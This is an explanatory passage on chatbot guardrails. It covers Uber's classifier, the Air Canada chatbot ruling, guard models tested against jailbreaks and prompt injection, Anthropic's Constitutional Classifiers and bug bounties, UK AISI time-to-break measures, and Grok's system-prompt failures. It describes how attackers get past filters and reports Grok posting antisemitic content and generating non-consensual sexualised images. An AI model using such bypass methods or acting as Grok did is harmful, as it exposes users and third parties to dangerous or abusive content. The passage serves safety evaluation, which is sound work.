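The blocklist did badly because nobody can list every subject a banking assistant should avoid. Adding it to the revised allowlist caught a few more bad messages but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages that were blocked. The test favours allowlists, since Pal and colleagues labelled the messages using the same list of permitted tasks they gave the classifier.

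Uber's choice of model shows how a deployer weighs the two kinds of error. The model it chose approved at least 99% of legitimate requests in a trial on one of Uber's own assistants, but let through 15% of a general set of attacks. A smaller model let through only 7% of the attacks, but was slower and blocked 7% to 15% of legitimate requests. Uber met its target of less than a tenth of a second per check partly by having the model output a single word and by reusing the processing of the instructions, which make up about 93% of the input.

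Uber reports that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. It reads only the user's message and the final reply, so an agent's actions in between need separate limits, like those described later for Claude Code.

### Who installs the guardrail

The deployer decides which of these checks to run, and may have to pay when a chatbot gets something wrong. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

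Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misinformed him and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada never explained what kind of software the chatbot used. Still, a deployer would be unwise to assume that it can avoid liability by blaming its chatbot.

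None of Llama Guard's categories covers misstating a refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did. That was a reliability problem, and Air Canada was better placed than any outside developer to prevent it because it knew its own fare rules. It could have required the chatbot to quote the policy page or sent all refund questions to staff.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer's own app has safeguards that other companies' products may lack. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reported on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

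Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on Claude. This is plausible because some safeguards are part of Anthropic's own app, such as the banner it introduced in 2024 to direct voters to an official source. Companies using the developer interface would have to build their own version.

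But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's web interface. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate, and Anthropic's own users had much the same problem. A harm classifier probably wouldn't help either group, because a wrong registration deadline doesn't look harmful.

### Guard models under attack

Guard models should do better against harmful requests, the problem they were built for. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine types of jailbreak. The set-ups protected two chatbots: Llama 3, which already refused most of the attacks, and the older Vicuna, which did not. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the chatbot's answer the highest harm rating. The table shows the attacks' average success rates against some of the set-ups.

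| Guardrail | Attacks succeeding on Llama 3 | Attacks succeeding on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama Guard, checking requests | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5% | 50.3% |
| GuardReasoner, checking requests | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | not shown |

Llama Guard blocked about 30% of the attacks on Llama 3 when it checked requests, but the attacks' success rate fell by only one percentage point. Most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway, which fits Karne's findings on filters. A guard can therefore catch many attacks while adding little protection. Wang and colleagues used the original 2023 version of Llama Guard, so later versions may do better.

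GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, gave much better protection but added some of the longest delays. Checking answers produced fewer false positives than checking requests, but took longer because the chatbot had to finish first. The guard model WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming when it was given only the request, and fewer than 5% when it was also given the answer.

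None of the set-ups worked well against an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages. On Llama 3, the attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 set-ups. Guards trained to spot harmful content also did poorly on prompt injections. Llama Guard missed 91% of 203 examples, and the best of the five guards tested on them missed 51%.

Attack tests can only show that the attempts made so far have failed. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic language. Each one turns a message into a list of numbers *x* and computes a score σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned values and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic messages through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points,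 with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* in every dimension. Because σ only ever increases, the lowest score anywhere in the box is at one of its corners:

lowest score = σ(Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *b*)

If this score is above the threshold, the classifier will flag every point in the box. All three classifiers failed, and they failed again when the researchers used several smaller boxes.

A failure here is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lowest-scoring corner may not correspond to any real sentence. A single box also has to fail if even one of the messages used to draw it scores below the threshold, and all three classifiers gave some of those toxic messages scores of 0.07 or less. The classifiers do miss toxic messages, but counting the misses would also have shown this. The best classifier had labelled 98.5% of the messages in a separate 200-message test correctly, which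 shows that a small test can reveal little about rare failures.

Kezins and colleagues also estimated the share of toxic messages each classifier would catch, which ranged from 55% to 90%. For the classifier with the 55% estimate, lowering the threshold raised the estimate to 100% but cut the classifier's accuracy on the 200-message test from 90% to 70.5%. The proofs cover only toxic language and the last step of each classifier's calculation, so they give no error rate for Llama Guard or any commercial filter.

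Adding layers helps some chatbots more than others. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first used a classifier to decide which requests needed extra protection. It labeled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then protected every request. Their final design puts markers around the user's text, tells the chatbot to treat that text as data and not as instructions, and reminds it of its safety obligations. The chatbot then rereads its answer separately from the conversation and replaces it with a refusal if it finds the answer harmful.

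They tested this defence on two small models, first with a fixed set of prompts and then with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts at each harmful request.

| | Qwen2.5, no defence | Qwen2.5, layered | Llama 3.1, no defence | Llama 3.1, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with fixed prompts | 34.0% | 9.7% | 21.7% | 4.0% |
| Success within ten attempts | 74.3% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 11.7% |
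| Harmless requests refused | 9.6% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 25.6% |

The harmless requests were worded to look alarming, so the refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use. The changes to the input caused most of the additional refusals. On Qwen2.5, rereading the answer provided most of the protection beyond that of a single input defence. On Llama 3.1, the layered defence did better than a simple safety reminder, but the difference was not statistically significant.

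Here the chatbot acts as its own checker, so the defence depends on how well the chatbot recognises harm. Bayoumi and colleagues recommend testing the defence on the model that will use it. A separate guard model would not depend on the chatbot's judgement, but it would need its own computing resources, and a deployer would still have to test it against attackers who can try more than once.

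## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: filters built against determined attackers

None of the guardrail set-ups that Wang and colleagues tested worked well against an automated attacker that could keep trying. Anthropic has tried to build filters that can withstand such attackers, concentrating on a few subjects where misuse could kill many people. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company has offered rewards for breaking them.

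The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a beginner trying to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to nearly every question in a long series, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works once would help this person little, but a universal jailbreak, which works reliably, would be as useful as a model with no safeguards. Anthropic's written release policy, covered in a later section, requires protection against this kind of misuse before the company releases models above a certain level of dangerous ability.

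### From a written list to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filter should block and what it should allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but allows school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. Sharma and colleagues found that a longer and clearer list of permitted subjects reduced false positives.

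To turn the list into training data, Anthropic uses a version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse requests. This model writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating and rephrasing the existing ones, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and having a model invent further attacks. It adds harmless requests collected from contractors and fine-tunes language models on the combined data.

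Meta's staff labelled nearly 14,000 examples by hand for Llama Guard. Anthropic can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new data, which is useful when attackers change their approach.

The first system had an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or fragment of a word) that Claude wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the service stopped the answer there.

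To train the output classifier, Anthropic labels each complete answer as harmful or harmless and teaches the classifier to predict that label from every partial version of the text. If *zᵢ* is the classifier's raw score after token *i*, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, the prediction after token *t* in the last part of training is the highest so far:

prediction = max(σ(*z*₁), σ(*z*₂), …, σ(*zₜ*))

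Training on the maximum token score matches how the service uses the filter, because a single high score ends the answer. But using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, since the classifier then learns from only one token per answer. Anthropic therefore starts with each token's own score and gradually shifts to the maximum.

A filter that reacts late could let harmful information through before stopping the rest of the answer. To check this, Sharma and colleagues cut off blocked answers where the service would have stopped them and had a model judge the text up to that point. Harmful information had already appeared in about 1.2% of jailbreak attempts.

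### The first bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report faults. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions. A participant could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten. An automated grader counted an answer if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

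Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports. Nine of these answered more than six questions, and none answered all ten.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. A filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past, so the bounty results are weak evidence about whether a usable filter could do as well.

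Anthropic then built a second version to block only chemical-weapons content, using smaller models and a longer list of permitted subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the research, reports that in a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

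The bounty hunters never attacked this version. The 0.38% figure also applies only to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons the bounty covered, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Another of their experiments compared the filters with Claude's own training by running a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normally trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Unlike Karne's filters, which mostly caught requests that the model would have refused anyway, these caught many that it would have answered.

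In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

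The rules made the attackers' task easier. A grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them and repair weaknesses. But a real attacker has no seven-day deadline, and the successful attacks came at the end of the week.

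The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of the original bounty. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a simple model of a process in which every step has to succeed. They assume that a person with a fully detailed answer completes a step 95% of the time, and a person with half the detail 50% of the time. Their best bounty hunter, on generous assumptions, got full detail for 60% of the questions and half the detail for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

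0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, the chance of success is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. The ratio between the two grows with the number of steps.

In the model, the steps are independent and nobody gets a second try, but real users can ask follow-up questions when something goes wrong. The model also describes a beginner who needs help throughout. A trained chemist stuck on one step might need only a partial jailbreak, so Willison's objection is strongest for skilled attackers.

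### Reading the answer together with the question

Further attacks on the first design exposed a gap between its two classifiers: the output classifier did not receive the question as input, and some answers cannot be judged without it. For example, "The second one, but use twice as much" could be advice about a cake or about something dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier that first checks the request alone, then checks each new part of the answer together with the preceding conversation. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training, but it was a larger model than the old output classifier, and using it to check every answer made the filters 50% more expensive to run.

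Attackers who get past filters by disguising what they want often get worse answers. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker is in effect getting help from a much weaker model. The difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's performance less.

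To save money, Anthropic next added a cheaper classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, to screen all traffic first. It passed anything suspicious, about 10% of exchanges, to the stronger main classifier, and only that one could block an answer. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time and the user never notices it, so Anthropic could set the first threshold very low.

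If running the stronger classifier on everything costs 1, the two stages together cost about

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of this compute. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the arrangement cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. To save much more, Anthropic had to reduce the compute used by the first stage.

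### Probes that read the model's activations

While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The service normally discards them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀ*ψₜ* + *b*)

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is a list of learned weights (one per activation), and *b* is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

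A probe adds very little computation because Claude has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe used in this way gives a new score at every token, and one high score can end the answer. An odd word in a harmless chemistry lesson might produce a brief spike. Anthropic therefore averages the raw scores, *z* = *W*ᵀ*ψ* + *b*, over 16 neighbouring tokens during training:

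average = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 6. The high score alone gives a probability of harm of 99.8%, but the average score of −1.5 gives 18%. Harmful passages tend to produce high scores for many tokens in a row, so their average stays high. Performance was best with windows of around 16 tokens and fell with much shorter or longer ones. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

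Another difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If two conversations open with the same safe paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training pushes the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50%.

Anthropic weights each token's error in proportion to exp(average score / *τ*), where *τ* controls how strongly high scores dominate. Tokens with low scores then have little influence, so the probe can score the safe opening as safe. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

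On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another separate classifier's scores did. This gives the pair some of the independence that defence-in-depth needs and that Karne found lacking in other filters. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same test data, which slightly inflates the results, but weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked nearly as well.

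### The final system

Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 starts with a probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the system decides on a weighted average of the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests and used about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

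The company had offered bounties on all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability in the table is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
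|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company describes the final system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a small sample and a different version. In the table, Anthropic's later implementation of the first design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two designs in between refused less than the final one.

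The evidence for better resistance is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage one, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were as weak as the first design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations crudely assume that each query is an independent attempt with the same chance of success.

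The four designs also guarded three different Claude models, and their tests differed. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants practice material and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better preparation should help attackers, so the low counts for the newer designs are encouraging. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only a few questions, so some participants may have stopped looking for such attacks or reporting them.

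### Testing the claim of no universal jailbreak

Anthropic's announcement in January 2026 emphasised that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. That result depends partly on the definition used, which required an attack to get the model to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and the single high-risk vulnerability they found yielded answers to at least six of eight.

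A footnote in the same paper gives a stronger reason not to rely on the bounty result. The bounty on the two-stage system also produced no jailbreak that answered every question, in nearly three times as many queries. But expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The footnote doesn't cover the final system, whose probe may have closed some of the gaps that bounty missed, but a shorter bounty with the same result gives little assurance that it did.

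In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced that it had used universal jailbreaks to defeat the best-defended systems, including deployed classifiers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the start of a period in which attackers found jailbreaks more easily. By April the Institute needed less than six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

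A successful bounty report is strong evidence that the filter fails, because Anthropic can repeat the attack. An absence of reports shows only that these participants did not succeed with the time and reward they were given. The 2025 public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work. At that rate, testers would find none in 1,736 hours about 63% of the time, so the January 2026 result of no universal jailbreaks in that many hours could have come from a filter no better than the one that failed a year earlier.

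The participants also differ from the people Anthropic most wants to stop. For the first bounty, Anthropic selected applicants partly for their ethical judgement. It paid them once they got answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a more serious jailbreak. An attacker who values a working jailbreak at far more than $35,000 can keep it secret and go on using it.

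Bounties can also exaggerate a filter's weakness. Many of the best-scoring reports in the first bounty relied on flaws in the automated grading. Some answers scored well because they were very long, or because they contained general science that the grader could not distinguish from usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores implied.

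Some faults appear only when people attack the complete product. One report in the first bounty initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user before the answer stopped. Testing the classifier on stored conversations would not have revealed this error.

A count of successful attacks also leaves out much of what makes an attack serious. For example, a jailbreak known only to one expert team would count the same as a prompt that anyone can copy from a website. CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. Anthropic's bounties mainly measure the first of these.

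### How long safeguards take to break

The UK AI Security Institute measures how much time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which allows it to compare systems even when all of them eventually fail. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

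The time required to break some systems had risen sharply. The Institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Much of the difference arose because a publicly known attack worked on the first model, while the team had to invent a new one for the second.

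Davies (2025), whose team at the Institute runs these tests, gave approximate times for other comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month.

| Comparison | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different subjects | Biological misuse: 5 hours | Other harmful requests: 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different providers | 5 hours | 30 minutes |

A claim that a model has strong safeguards can therefore be accurate for biology even though users can easily get the model to produce other harmful material. A developer can build a filter for one subject and rely on the model's training for the rest. Biology may also be easier to defend because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. Protection can also vary within a subject, and the Institute found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

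The Institute attributes the gains mainly to the effort that companies put into building and testing defences, rather than to the models' growing capability. In a competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, people attacked many models. More capable models were slightly more robust, but capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be harder to protect if its filter does not improve with it, because a weak filter may be unable to interpret everything the model can write.

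This result is about the models being attacked, but Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built from larger Claude models caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. Better models can therefore strengthen defences if the developer spends the money to turn them into filters.

Davies calls time to break "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the skill of one team and on which attacks its members already know. The 40-fold figure also comes from a single pair of models. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer, and it cautions that the figures measure whether a model complies, not whether a beginner could use the answer. Davies added that attackers had become more sophisticated each time the defences improved, so a system that took 7 hours to break in 2025 may take less time now.

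The Institute needs access to new models to keep the measurements current. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Without that access, outsiders must rely more on the developers' own bounties and on the testers each developer chooses.

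## Grok: rules written as instructions, and limits added after release

Anthropic's filters needed purpose-built training data and thousands of hours of attack testing, whereas a system prompt is only text that a developer can rewrite in minutes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has repeatedly edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to change what it will say. Grok answers users in public on X, the social network Musk owns, so when an instruction goes wrong, anyone can read the resulting posts.

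### A guardrail made of words

Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over what users type. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that an edit to the prompt takes effect immediately, without retraining or new code. The paper notes that within months, Anthropic's prompts for Claude went from allowing some fiction with sexual or violent themes to forbidding graphic versions of it. It also says that developers rarely report systematic testing of their prompts.

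Rules written as instructions are so easy to change that one person can do it. In February 2025, Grok briefly followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). The company removed it after users found it in the prompt, which they could read.

A stricter prompt also does little to help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. Some prompts told the model to answer where possible, and others told it to refuse anything that might enable harm. The researchers then separated two reasons why a refusal rate might rise. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the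 model refuses, *FA* is the share of safe ones it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here *d′* measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and *c* measures its overall tendency not to refuse. The average *c* was 0.553 under the "answer" prompts and 0.302 under the "refuse" prompts, and all 13 models had a lower *c* under the "refuse" prompts. The prompts changed *d′* much less, and not consistently. If *d′* stays at 2.35, a typical value, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from the open-weight models.

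The same wording can also affect two models differently. One persona instruction in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) made the small model Qwen3-8B significantly less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), specially fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler 31% of the time with no system prompt, 69% of the time with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", and 0% of the time with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. Nobody would deploy those models, but it would be hard to guess from the wording which instruction was safe.

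### July 2025

In early July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. According to Business Today (2025), by the evening of July 6 Grok's published system prompt included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

Another update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies 16 hours after the update went live.

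In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI apologised and said the update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Its staff experimented with the instructions to find the cause and blamed three passages:

- Grok should "tell it like it is", with the addition that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
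- It should "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response.
- It should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

A company could give the second and third instructions to a customer-service bot without much worry. xAI said the same instructions led Grok, on X, to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to echo whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

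Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In reporting carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok "easily falsified". Some of the Nazi references did appear without prompting, which supports Johnston. xAI's longer account is more plausible because it traces the problem to the company's own instructions, though xAI is the only source for what its experiments found.

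Training may have contributed too. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, based on Business Insider's reporting, describes a project in which xAI told workers to train Grok to watch for "creeping political correctness" and avoid excessive caution on topics that might offend. With that training, weaker instructions in the prompt might be enough to produce the same behavior.

To fix the problem, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that it added a check on the output as well as new instructions. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt on July 9 and added a similar one on July 12. On July 15, xAI instructed Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

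xAI had already promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompt, after Grok brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. NDTV reported that the company blamed that incident on an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders catch a bad line, as they did in February. The lines xAI blamed in July, however, came in through a code change, and a published prompt is a useful check only if it matches everything the running system gives the model.

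### Sexualised images of real people

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people with a short request to Grok. Users could have Grok remove someone's clothes or put the person in a bikini or a sexual position. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contrasts this with earlier "nudifier" apps, which required users to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then distribute it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply replaced all these steps, often using a photo the victim had posted there.

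Three groups estimated the scale within weeks. The research organisation AI Forensics based its study on 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative count of sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It counted 12,995 as sexualised and scaled the result up, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The last row of the table gives a later measurement by Fontana and colleagues, taken after X had restricted the feature.

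| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share | Scaled-up total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% | none |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | 3% | none |

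The 65% figure comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point. There is more uncertainty about what the images were. CCDH counted images of people in revealing clothing such as swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who asked for the edit themselves.

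CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images produced over the 11 days showed children. That corresponds to about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone allows a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

### Restrictions and tests of whether they worked

X's first restriction, on January 9, limited the feature to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could misuse it, but paying users still could. On January 14, X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. It also announced location-based blocks, which RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes as preventing users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. These blocks don't protect victims whose photos are edited by someone in a country where the images are legal.

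On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and some images remained available at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

The best evidence on the restrictions comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected two million public conversations with Grok and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image they could still retrieve. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

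This figure and CCDH's 65% measure different things, although the gap between them suggests that the restrictions helped a great deal. Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. They also started from conversations that contained an image, so they could not measure how many requests Grok refused. The 3% may also be somewhat low. When the researchers checked 200 conversations by hand, Qwen3.5's scores implied that it had wrongly cleared about one of the 100 it cleared. If that rate held for everything it cleared, the true share would be closer to 4%, though a single miss is weak evidence.

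Many of the successful requests were blatant, and about 42% of the confirmed cases involved removing clothes or otherwise increasing nudity. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the cases, an average of about 34 each in a 37-day sample. Reviewing accounts after a few such requests would have stopped much of the misuse.

Reuters tests also found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform.

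### What regulators did

Governments in Asia acted first. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia on January 11, and the Philippines on January 16. They lifted some of the bans after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

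Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X, the network that displayed the images, on January 12 and kept it open after X announced its new restrictions. The penalty can reach £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. But the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content, and on February 3 Ofcom concluded that it had no jurisdiction in the case over xAI, the company that built the model.

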